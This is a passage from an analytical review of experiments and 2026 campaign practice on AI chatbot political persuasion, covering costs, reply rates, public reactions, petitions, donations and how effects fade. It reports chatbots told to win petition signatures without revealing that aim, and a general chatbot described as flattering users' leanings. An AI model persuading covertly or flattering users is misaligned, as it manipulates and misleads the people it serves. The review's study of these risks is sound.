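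The researchers attribute the improvement since 2025 to more capable models, but they also changed the instructions. The 2025 chatbots followed detailed advice from deep canvassing and typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a conversation. In the two newer experiments, the chatbots wrote a median of 614 and 757 words. The improvement may come partly from newer models and partly from dropping the canvassing advice and writing twice as much.

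These comparisons also don't account for the audience's time. Reading 614 words and typing replies takes several minutes, while the advertisement lasted a minute at most. A chatbot that is one and a half times as persuasive but needs several times as much attention could be the worse choice for a campaign that struggles to get people's attention.

Experiments with written messages can give participants about the same amount to read from humans and AI. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked eight American political consultants to write messages of under 200 words for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote messages of similar length from nearly the same request. Each of the 4,955 participants saw one message on each issue, except a control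 group that saw none.

On average, GPT-4's messages were 2 to 3 points more persuasive than the consultants' on a 100-point scale. But its lead came from right-leaning messages, such as those in favour of deportations. On left-leaning messages, GPT-4 and the consultants did about equally well. All eight consultants were Democrats, so the most likely explanation is that they were worse at making arguments they didn't believe, though their right-leaning messages were no shorter than their other messages.

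GPT-4, now a very old model, appears to have matched these consultants on their own side of politics. But the experiment compared it with the first draft of a professional working alone. Consultants often work in teams and may spend weeks on a message, and they may not normally write short arguments.

Professional experience may also help less than the objection assumes. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues measured the effects of 172 political messages on 21 issues in a survey experiment with 23,167 people. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict which messages would work. Both groups did barely better than chance, and practitioners with more experience or knowledge of the issue did no better than their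 colleagues.

Nine in ten of those practitioners said they helped to develop messages for a living. If they can't tell a strong message from a weak one, there is less reason to think that a panel of consultants would have been more persuasive than the chatbots in the other experiments. But people who are poor at recognising good messages may still be good at writing them or at handling a live conversation. Campaigns can also make up for poor intuition by testing their messages in surveys and using only the best. The toughest professional benchmark for AI would be an advertisement that had won such a test, though an AI campaign could run the same tests on its own messages.

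### The professionals nobody has tested

Hackenburg and colleagues paid the human persuaders, gave them advance notice and let them choose their subjects, and AI still beat all four groups. The objection that the humans were an unfair comparison therefore no longer counts against the claim that AI can out-persuade trained people in typed conversation with willing strangers. A narrower doubt remains about other professions and other settings.

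Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes typical professionals from the best humans in a field, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. Linch thinks current AI beats professionals in experiments but probably not in the real world. The debaters were among the best in the world at competitive debating, where judges decide the winner, but they had much less practice at changing the mind of the person they were arguing with. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves suggest that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

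Lobbyists differ even more from the human persuaders in these experiments. They couldn't use their access or reputation in a single anonymous chat, and their usual audience is better informed. In the British study, AI's lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Legislative staff who specialise in an issue would know far more than either group, so the lead might be smaller still with them, but that is a guess based on a small difference among members of the public.

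Campaign strategists decide which voters to contact, on which issue and when. The experiments made those decisions for both the human and AI persuaders, so they can't show whether AI would make them better than an experienced strategist. Working America's results suggest that choosing the right voters can matter more than what the canvasser says to them.

AI may not have to be more persuasive than human canvassers to be useful to a campaign that needs many conversations. At the £140 an hour that the researchers paid, a 14-minute conversation with a canvasser costs about £33, not counting the time spent waiting for someone to talk to. An equally persuasive chatbot would be far cheaper, provided that voters were as willing to answer it.

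## Whether voters will talk to a persuasive chatbot

The experiments measure how much a conversation persuades a paid participant. A campaign's total effect is that figure multiplied by the number of people it contacts and the share of them who will talk to its chatbot without being paid. Doubling that share would increase the total effect as much as making the chatbot twice as persuasive.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that how many minds a message changes usually depends more on how many people it reaches than on how persuasive it is, because audience size varies more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones.

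The evidence on AI fits this pattern. In the contest with human persuaders, AI was nearly three times as persuasive as unselected online workers, the weakest group. A Russian operator generated seven posts from one prompt, and the most viewed post got more than 2,600 times as many views as the least viewed.

Persuasiveness matters more when a campaign can't enlarge its audience. A party targeting 50,000 undecided voters in one district can't find a hundred times as many, so it has to persuade more of the ones it contacts. But it still needs those voters to reply, because a chatbot, unlike an advertisement, can do very little to persuade people who only look at its message.

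### What it costs to start a conversation

In early 2025 Chen and colleagues tried to find out how much it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot, in this case about college tuition for illegal immigrants. They first recruited people through advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, without paying them to take part. The advertisements cost $199.74, reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks. They led to only 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message, or about one for every 264 accounts reached.

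The team then offered a $1 gift card. Of the 8,253 people who saw this advertisement, 248 took the survey and 102 typed something to the chatbot, about one in 81. Payment roughly tripled the response, but it also attracted people who mainly wanted the dollar. In 59% of the conversations the person typed nothing, and at least 66 of the 168 people who gave an email address to collect the money never wrote to the chatbot. Only 73 people typed two or more messages.

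Conversations were cheapest on Prolific, the paid survey panel, at about $2.39 each, including the participant's payment, Prolific's fee and the cost of running the model.

Chen and colleagues calculated the number of persuaded voters from the effect that remained five weeks after their first survey experiment, about 5 percentage points. A "persuaded voter" here means one extra supporter of the tuition policy, not an extra vote for a candidate. At 5 points, persuading one person takes 20 conversations, which cost about $74 with unpaid recruitment on Meta, $53 with the gift card and $48 on Prolific. Counting only conversations in which the person typed at least two messages raises the gift card figure to about $73.

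The team compared these costs with an estimated $100 per persuaded voter for YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. Chatbots were cheaper, but they would be hard to use on a large scale. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults might persuade 57,000, and even that estimate may be too high because people tend to respond better to a university than to other sponsors.

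### A discount for advertisements only

The $100 figure assumes that the chatbot's effect would be as large in a real campaign as in a survey. Chen and colleagues left that effect at 100% of its experimental size, but cut the advertisement's effect to 1% to allow for the difference between the two settings.

Chen and colleagues took the 1% from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. They told these experts that a video had raised support for an immigration policy by 16 points in a survey experiment, then asked how much of that effect would remain after one day if people saw the video as an unskippable YouTube advertisement during a real campaign. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They did not ask the experts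 about chatbots.

The table shows what happens when the same discount applies to both methods. The costs are per persuaded voter.

| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Full effect remains | 14% remains | 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta recruitment | $3.68 | $74 | $526 | $7,360 |
| Chatbot, Meta recruitment with $1 gift card | $2.64 | $53 | $377 | $5,280 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 | $4,780 |
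| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $1 | $7 | $100 |

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with an advertisement, assuming that the chatbots kept their full effect and the advertisement kept 1% of its effect. If both effects were discounted equally, the advertisement would be far cheaper, because the two were about equally persuasive in the team's experiments, but a view costs five cents and a conversation costs several dollars.

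Applying the same discount to chatbots and advertisements is probably too harsh on chatbots, because the count of conversations already excludes people who typed nothing, while the count of advertisement viewers includes some who looked away. But even if a chatbot kept its full effect, unpaid recruitment would cost $74 per persuaded voter, about ten times as much as an advertisement at the experts' median discount. The chatbot would be cheaper only if the advertisement kept less than about 1.4% of its effect.

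The comparison with chatbots also depends on the price of advertising. Chen and colleagues assumed $50 per 1,000 views, an estimate from practitioners who had bought advertisements in the 2024 election, but data from Google suggested $2.70 to $8.10. At those lower prices, an advertisement that kept only 1% of its effect would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, less than with any of the chatbots.

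Some of the other assumptions favour the advertisement. Its effect was measured with a three-minute video, much longer than a typical campaign advertisement, and newer chatbots have been about one and a half times as persuasive as an advertisement on the same issue. Correcting for these would change the comparison much less than the 74-fold difference in the cost of reaching one person.

But recruitment costs could fall a lot. The Meta trials cost less than $500 in total, and a campaign that tested hundreds of invitations would probably find better ones. Chen and colleagues say they may have overstated the chatbot's real effect, partly because people on Prolific engaged with it more readily than people who came from Meta. They conclude that chatbots do not yet pose a much greater risk of mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as more people use them.

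### Text-message chatbots in the 2026 campaigns

American campaigns have since tried to start conversations by text message. A campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and policy pages, and the vendor builds a chatbot that answers from them. According to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a human almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

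The chatbots write much less than the ones in the experiments. Tom Carroll, chief executive of the vendor Convos, told KERA News that the era of the long political text was over. His company recommends that chatbots write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. Keeping messages this short may get more replies, but it gives up the long, fact-filled answers that gave AI its lead over expert human persuaders.

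One of the largest known uses of a persuasive chatbot came before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used a Convos chatbot to text people it had identified as undecided. According to WPR's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 (a little under 1%) responded.

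Other campaigns had similar results. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people talked with his chatbot.

Some vendors quote higher response rates. Marty Santalucia of Vector told KERA News that 5–10% of people respond to texts, but his own totals work out to only about one conversation for every 100 texts. The difference may arise because some people reply only once, perhaps to ask the sender to stop, and because some voters receive several texts. According to CMOtech, another vendor, aKillion, and its partner Subtext said their response rate had reached 4.77% at its highest, almost five times what they consider normal for the business. Because that figure is a peak, the average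 must have been lower.

Santalucia told CBS News that 10–20% of the few people who reply keep talking for at least an hour. He described a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before. The chatbot had identified itself as a digital assistant at the start. Voluntary conversations can therefore be deeper than the ten-minute chats in the experiments, but perhaps only one or two people per thousand texts have such conversations.

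### From conversations to votes

None of these figures measures how many votes the chatbots won. Vendors count conversations, and the people who reply may already support the candidate or only want to argue. To illustrate the scale, the table uses the assumption in Chen and colleagues' cost exercise that conversations win over 5 in every 100 people. The last column keeps only 14% of that effect, though experts suggested this discount for video advertisements.

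| Campaign or firm | Contacted | Conversations | Votes at 5 in 100 | Votes if 14% of the effect remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 1.1 million people | 10,000 | 500 | 70 |
| Vector Political, all clients | 3 million texts | 35,000 | 1,750 | 245 |
| Parsi campaign, West Virginia | 23,000 texts | 400 | 20 | 3 |

With twice as many conversations, the Wisconsin chatbot would still have won only about 1,000 votes at the full effect and 140 at the reduced one. Taylor won by 20 percentage points, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Republicans Hit Bottom in Supreme Court Race* (2026), so the texts can't have decided the outcome.

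The race should also have been a good one for persuasion. Two weeks before the election, a poll found that most voters hadn't chosen a candidate and only 12% had heard or read a lot about the contest. Kalla and Broockman would expect voters who know little to be the easiest for campaigns to persuade. Each conversation may therefore have had a much larger effect than a chatbot conversation could have in a presidential race, but about 99% of the people who received a text never had one.

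The cost per vote depends mainly on the reply rate. If each text cost five cents, an invented price, sending 1.1 million would cost $55,000, or $5.50 for each person who replied. At 5 votes per 100 conversations, that is $110 per vote. If the conversations produced only 14% as many votes, it would be nearly $800.

The hypothetical candidate who trails by 10,000 votes would need between 100,000 and 250,000 conversations to catch up. At Vector's rate of one conversation for every 86 texts, the campaign would have to send between 8.6 million and 21 million texts. Few states have that many voters, so it would have to text the same people repeatedly and rely on them to keep reading.

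The numbers look more significant nationally, because American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle. At Vector's rate, a billion texts would produce nearly 12 million conversations. These would be spread across thousands of races and both parties, and the rate could fall as the novelty wears off. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters already ignore campaign texts and that Apple now offers filters that move them out of the main inbox. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, told KERA News that AI shouldn't be used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

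Campaigns may also want these conversations for the information they provide about voters. Convos scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). Parsi's campaign received every transcript and planned to have human callers follow up, and Parsi personally called voters whom the system rated as strongly opposed. Working America gained most of its votes by finding the people who responded to its message, so information about 400 voters could be worth more than the three to 20 votes in the table.

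### How a campaign could measure the effect

A vendor could test whether its chatbot persuades anyone by copying the design of Working America's doorstep trials. Once a voter replied, software could randomly assign them to the persuasive chatbot or to one that only explained how to vote. A later survey could compare the two groups.

By a common rule of thumb, a reliable test for a 5-point effect on vote choice needs about 1,600 people in each group. Vector's 35,000 conversations would be more than enough if enough of those people answered the survey. But the experts' median implies an effect of about 0.7 points (14% of 5), and a test for that needs about 80,000 people in each group. Even a busy vendor could fail to detect it.

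Uneven dropout can make such a test unreliable. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an automated agent on social media to try to reproduce the doorstep conversations about transgender people. The agent detected what a person was talking about and chose a suitable message from a prepared script, which included other people's experiences.

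The estimated effects were positive and statistically significant after adjustments. But people dropped out of the comparison groups at different rates. When Offer-Westort and colleagues calculated the range of effects possible given the dropouts' unknown answers, it included zero. The study is encouraging for automated canvassing but doesn't settle whether it works.

### Whether people resent being contacted by AI

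Some people in the texting business think campaigns shouldn't use these chatbots. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told KERA News that using generative AI to talk to voters was unethical, though a disclosure would make it "a lot better". Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressives, said the risks outweighed the benefits because a chatbot could give false information or say something horrific in the candidate's voice.

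The public seems to share some of this distaste. In February and March 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about an opposing campaign that wanted to contact people like them. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an AI chatbot would make contact, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

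People judged AI outreach more harshly on five of the six outcomes in both countries. On seven-point scales, they rated its acceptability 0.58 points lower in the United States and 0.55 points lower in Britain, and rated the organisation behind it 0.55 and 0.48 points lower, respectively. They also saw it as a greater threat to their freedom, expected less benefit from it and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future.

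The exception was willingness to take part, which was almost the same for AI and human outreach. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people were already so unwilling to talk to an opposing campaign that their willingness couldn't fall much further. That can't be the whole explanation, because there was still room for it to fall. Average willingness was 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain on a scale from 1 to 7, and British participants were less willing when the stated aim was persuasion.

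Stated willingness is a poor guide to behaviour. The average answers, near the middle of the scale, might suggest that a large minority would take part, but in the 2026 campaigns about one text in 100 led to a conversation. The study is more useful for comparing AI with human outreach than for predicting how many people would reply to either.

The penalty could matter because far more people receive a text than talk to the chatbot. In the Wisconsin illustration, 10,000 conversations won 500 votes. The campaign would lose as many votes if one in every 2,200 people who didn't reply turned against the candidate out of irritation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured opinions of a described campaign, not votes, so there is no evidence that campaigns lose votes this way. Their participants were also thinking about an opponent's campaign on an issue they cared about, and people may be more forgiving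 of their own side.

Describing the chatbot as a source of information may not make voters more willing to talk to it. In Britain, several parts of the AI penalty were larger for outreach meant only to inform than for outreach meant to persuade, apparently because people already disliked persuasive outreach. The Wisconsin texts took the informational approach, offering a "virtual assistant" to answer questions about Taylor's record.

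But some people may prefer a chatbot. British participants who usually avoided political conversations responded relatively better to the AI invitation. This result gives some support to Alter's suggestion to CBS News that chatbots might reach people who won't open the door to an organiser. Andrew Missey, a co-founder of Convos, told Campaigns & Elections that some people reply more readily and talk for longer when they know they are texting with AI, though he described the evidence as anecdotal.

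Once a conversation has started, telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had one version of the chatbot identify itself as an AI and another pose as Nicole, a teacher in Texas. The two were equally persuasive. Campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell recipients in the first message if they are texting with a virtual assistant. If disclosure makes chatbots less effective there, it will probably be by discouraging people from replying.

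### Voters who already ask chatbots for advice

People who expect AI to have a large influence can reply that campaigns don't need to invite voters to talk to a chatbot, because voters are starting the conversations themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* cites Pew Research Center survey results showing that about half of American adults use chatbots and about 42% of those users search for information with them. That would be roughly one adult in five, though the figure covers every kind of information, not just information about voting.

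Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief* (2026) reports polling, presented at an event in June 2026, in which 15% of voters said they planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Another 62% planned to use Google, which often places an AI-written summary above its results. Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign technology for Democrats, so it has an interest in showing that AI matters. People also don't always do what they plan. Even so, 15% is more than ten times the share of people who talked to the Wisconsin chatbot.

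These voters can be very engaged. NPR describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Higher Ground Labs mentions a California voter who faced 61 candidates for governor and uploaded his ballot to Claude. Nobody paid either of them, and both were presumably more attentive than someone taking a survey for a fee.

But the chatbots they used hadn't been instructed to persuade them. ChatGPT told Johnson that it could compare candidates by criteria he chose, but that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. The large effects in the experiments came from models instructed to argue for one side, and a campaign can't give that instruction to the ChatGPT or Claude that voters use at home. So high engagement with general chatbots doesn't mean that voters would engage with a party's chatbot, or that the experimental effects apply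 to the conversations they already have.

A general chatbot could still influence an election if its answers leaned slightly to one side. In an invented example, a lean that moved 15% of voters by half a point would shift the whole electorate by an average of 0.075 points. That is more than the 0.05 points from a campaign chatbot that moved 1% of voters by 5 points, as Tappin's argument implies.

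The calculation assumes that the answers push everyone the same way. The voters and experts NPR interviewed worried more about flattery. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser" that speaks well of whatever he leans towards. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's influence at Johns Hopkins University, said that a chatbot may select information that strengthens users' existing leanings, so they become more confident without learning much. If so, Democrats and Republicans would both become surer of themselves, and the effects on the election result would largely cancel out. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts something closer to this, that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns.

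Some experimental evidence suggests that a consistent slant can influence people who only asked for information. In one series of experiments, people put questions to a simulated voice assistant whose answers researchers had deliberately biased towards a candidate. The answers shifted people's preferences, and repeated exposure shifted them further. Because these people were taking part in a study and the researchers had added the bias, the result shows that a slanted assistant could have this effect, but not that today's chatbots do.

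Repeated use may also build trust. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people form relationships with them, but they tested only a single conversation. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) notes that many users already turn to chatbots for emotional or mental health support. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year might be swayed more by its remarks about a candidate than by a campaign text.

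Campaigns can try to influence these conversations indirectly by changing the sources chatbots use. Practitioners who collected hundreds of chatbot answers about the California governor's race said at Higher Ground Labs' event that the models drew heavily on local non-profit news sites, Facebook posts and the state's official page of candidate statements. Only one of the four candidates they tracked had submitted a statement to that page. When models didn't search the web, some described a candidate's 2020 presidential campaign but had no information about the same person's current run for governor.

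A candidate who fills in the official page may therefore reach more voters through chatbots than one who pays for a texting program, and at almost no cost. A covert operator could also gain influence if a popular chatbot cited their fake news site, even if few people read the site itself.

Any such influence would probably be greatest in obscure races. Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots for races with little news coverage, and Tyler Black of Nashville used them for local candidates but not for the House or Senate. Voters in those races have fewer other sources, often have no strong opinion, and are less likely to notice a mistake. To guard against mistakes, Black checks one chatbot's answers against another's. Batista considers this better than asking the same model twice but hasn't seen evidence for it.

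## Whether changed opinions last and lead to action

Changing a voter's mind in September helps a campaign win in November only if the voter still holds the new opinion and casts a ballot. Before then, the voter may forget the conversation or hear the other side's reply. Most experiments on AI persuasion record opinions within minutes of the chat, too early to observe either.

A changed opinion doesn't have to last to lead to some political acts. People can sign a petition or give money during the conversation, and the campaign has what it wanted even if they lose interest the next day. A vote usually comes later, so it depends on how much of the effect remains.

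### Signing real petitions

In September 2025 and March 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether chatbots could get people to act. They recruited 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both studies, and assigned them petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to pig welfare. The researchers instructed the models to get a signature without revealing that aim. The conversations averaged about seven minutes.

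To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click a button, and they could give up at any point. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation. The second study used newer models, some different petitions and instructions designed to produce action, so it's unclear which change led to the larger effect.

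The chatbots also affected how much money people gave and raised. In the first study, participants gave 4.9% more of a small bonus, or about 8p, to the organisation behind the petition. They could also raise money for it by clicking a button up to 100 times, at 3p a click. This task took the most effort and showed the weakest effect. Persuaded participants made only 2.3 more clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

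Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that the effects in their own studies were similar to, and often larger than, those of canvassing and direct messages. But the experiments they reviewed varied widely, and neither of their own studies included a human persuader. They also acknowledge that signing a petition takes little effort. Voting takes more, so the clicking task may be a better guide to voting than the petition signatures are.

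### Why the most convincing chatbot may not get the most signatures

The same two studies tested whether the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also gained the most signatures. The first study combined five models with three types of conversation to make 15 versions, and the second had eight versions, each with a different persuasive strategy. Across versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, where 0 would mean no linear relationship.

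These correlations rest on very few data points. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and a correlation of 0.18 across eight versions is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes a relationship harder to detect. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance could shift each of those figures by up to about three points. The studies found no evidence of a link, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

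The correlations also compare versions of the chatbot, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign than people who didn't.

The results for factual information are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. In the second study, telling a model to supply facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but gained the fewest signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with about 20 for the other strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from a model that could choose among all the techniques.

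In the first study, facts about the issue nearly tripled the effect on opinions but made little difference to signing. Signing rose by about 12 points with facts and 13 points with randomly chosen prompts. Together, the two studies suggest that extra facts change opinions more but don't produce more signatures. It's less certain that extra facts put people off signing.

Participants' own reports fit this reading. Versions that people said they had learned more from also changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies. The correlations between reported learning and signing were slightly below zero.

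One reason may be that the chats mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did (those who rated their agreement above 5 on a seven-point scale before the chat). Supporters had less room to move up the scale, but a check suggested that this didn't explain the pattern. Someone who already agrees that asylum seekers should be allowed to work may still need a reason to sign the petition now.

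A ranking based only on opinions can therefore mislead a campaign. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* ranks Claude models first and Grok last, based on opinions measured immediately after the conversation. A party that wants to win over opponents could find that ranking useful. A pressure group that wants its supporters to write to their MPs would need a different test. In the petition experiments, the results were broadly similar whichever company's model participants talked to.

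In experiments, conversations with AI changed opinions more than written messages did, and instructing the AI to use many facts changed them more than instructing it to use deep canvassing. Nobody knows whether either result holds for petition signatures or turnout. Vargiu and Nai note that in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, the chatbots were better at persuading opponents than at mobilising supporters. Those chatbots relied heavily on facts and seldom urged people to vote, which may partly explain their weak effect on supporters.

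### Raising money against professional canvassers

AI changed people's opinions on policy more than expert human persuaders did, apparently because it made more claims. If facts don't lead people to act, AI might lose that advantage when the goal is action. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment comparing AI with human experts, where both tried to raise money for Save the Children.

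The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the earlier experiments. They instructed it to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, which is a different kind of information from facts about a political issue. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

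Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. The difference was 14.7 points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). Talking with AI increased the proportion of people who gave something by 6 percentage points, and the average donation among those who gave by about 13p.

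So AI's advantage over these professionals extends beyond opinions. Participants also rated AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, and the gap was largest for helping them form a concrete plan. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who felt convinced may have rated everything about their conversation partner more highly.

The experiment is less informative about larger sacrifices. Participants gave away part of a bonus they had just earned, and could lose at most £1. AppcoUK's 22,583 real donors gave about £36 on average. A canvasser who is good at persuading strangers to give £36 of their own money may have skills that don't help with a £1 decision. The contest also took place in a chat window, with one charity and one AI model.

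The size of the effect depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. In the first petition study, where the chatbots' main task was to win signatures, they raised donations by only 4.9 points of the bonus, less than a quarter of the increase in the other experiment. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different charities and models.

### How quickly the effects fade

Several teams have contacted participants again weeks or months later. The teams used different scales, so their results are easiest to compare by the share of the original effect that remained.

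| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Effect at first | Effect later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, chatbot | 5 weeks | 0.363 on a five-point scale | 0.206 | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, video of a teacher | 5 weeks | 0.349 on a five-point scale | 0.196 | 56% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o on British policies | 1 month | not compared here | not compared here | 36–42% |
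| Lin and colleagues, US presidential candidates | 1 month or more | 2.9-point gap between chatbots | about 1 point | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI in the expert contest | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, humans in the expert contest | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable | 5% |

After about a month, between a third and three fifths of the effect remained. The highest figure, 57%, is for the chatbot's effect on Chen and colleagues' index of three questions, and it depends partly on that measure. The chatbot's effect on the share of people who supported the tuition policy fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so only about two fifths of it remained. The video's effect faded at the same rate, which suggests that the decay isn't specific to AI.

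For the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone from the expert contest. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people answered again, about two thirds of the original participants. Most had had their conversations about ten months earlier. AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so the true effect could be close to zero or about a quarter of the original. The team didn't preregister this follow-up. People who had talked with AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with humans, and AI's advantage held when the researchers accounted for those who didn't return.

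The follow-ups suggest that the effect shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly. If a 12.9-point effect lost 60% of its size every month, only about 0.1 points would remain after five months. This pattern is only approximate, because the studies used different models, issues and participants. It is consistent with most people drifting back towards their old view within weeks while a few keep the new one.

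The results from Hackenburg and colleagues don't show that AI's effects last longer than those of human persuaders. AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive months later, but it had started with a much larger effect. The remaining human effect was measured at 0.4 points. If humans had kept 14% of their effect, as AI did, about 1 point would have remained, which is well within the margin of error of that measurement.

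About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The charity would have kept the first donations, but the result is discouraging for campaigns that need people to act months after a conversation.

Smaller studies outside the main persuasion experiments have mixed results. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made people feel warmer towards them, but a week later only a small part of the effect remained, mainly among the most extreme partisans.

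By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgement were at least as large after two weeks as they were immediately after the interactions. The study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result was barely statistically significant. It justifies a larger study, but it doesn't outweigh experiments with thousands of people in which the effects shrank over time.

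People may also forget the information that persuaded them. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a chatbot that answered questions about ballot measures or the official voter guide. With these tools available, the chatbot group did 18% better on detailed questions. A week later, when both groups took a similar quiz without help, their scores were about the same. The chatbot was neutral and wasn't designed to change votes. If facts change opinions, forgetting them may partly explain why opinions drift back, although people can keep an opinion long after they have forgotten the argument for it.

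### What a campaign could do with a short-lived effect

Any detectable effect after five to ten months is unusual, which is a reason for optimism about AI persuasion. In Kalla and Broockman's general-election trials, the effects of early contact had faded by polling day, though the effects of deep canvassing lasted at least four months in one experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain by participants answering inattentively or trying to please the researchers, which would answer a common objection to the original results.

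Still, 1.9 points is small, and it comes from conversations about policy. In conversations about presidential candidates, each American chatbot initially shifted opinions by 1.4 points. If a third of that shift lasted a month, it would be only about half a point.

The hypothetical candidate who trails by 10,000 votes needs more conversations the earlier they take place. If a chatbot wins over five in every 100 people, the candidate needs 100,000 conversations just before the vote. If they take place a month earlier, the candidate needs 250,000 if 40% of the effect survives, and more than 700,000 if 14% survives. These totals hold only if changes in voting choices fade at the same rate as changes in opinions on policies, which nobody has tested over so long a period.

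If persuasion fades, campaigns can contact people shortly before they vote. A chatbot that texted Wisconsin voters before the 2026 Supreme Court election invited questions "any time before you head to the polls on Tuesday", according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Software makes late contact easier because it can hold thousands of conversations in the final weekend, when a campaign would run out of canvassers.

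But a campaign that waits until the last weekend misses the many people who have already voted. In California in 2024, voting opened on 7 October, four weeks before election day. Persuasion also worked least well close to a general election in the American field trials, so in a presidential or Senate race, the effects of early conversations could fade and late ones might have little effect. Late contact is more promising in ballot measures and little-known local races.

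A campaign could also repeat the conversation to keep its effect from fading, but none of the follow-ups tested this. A second conversation might restore what had faded, or it might add little because the person has already heard the best arguments. The voter would also have to reply again, and few people reply to a campaign's texts even once.

The decay matters much less for petitions, donations and letters to officials, because a lobbying group can ask for a letter, for example, while the conversation is still going on. In the petition experiments, signing also meant agreeing to receive emails from the organisation, so it could contact supporters again. The strongest evidence for lasting political consequences may therefore come from what people do on the spot rather than from the opinions they leave with.

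### The missing evidence on votes

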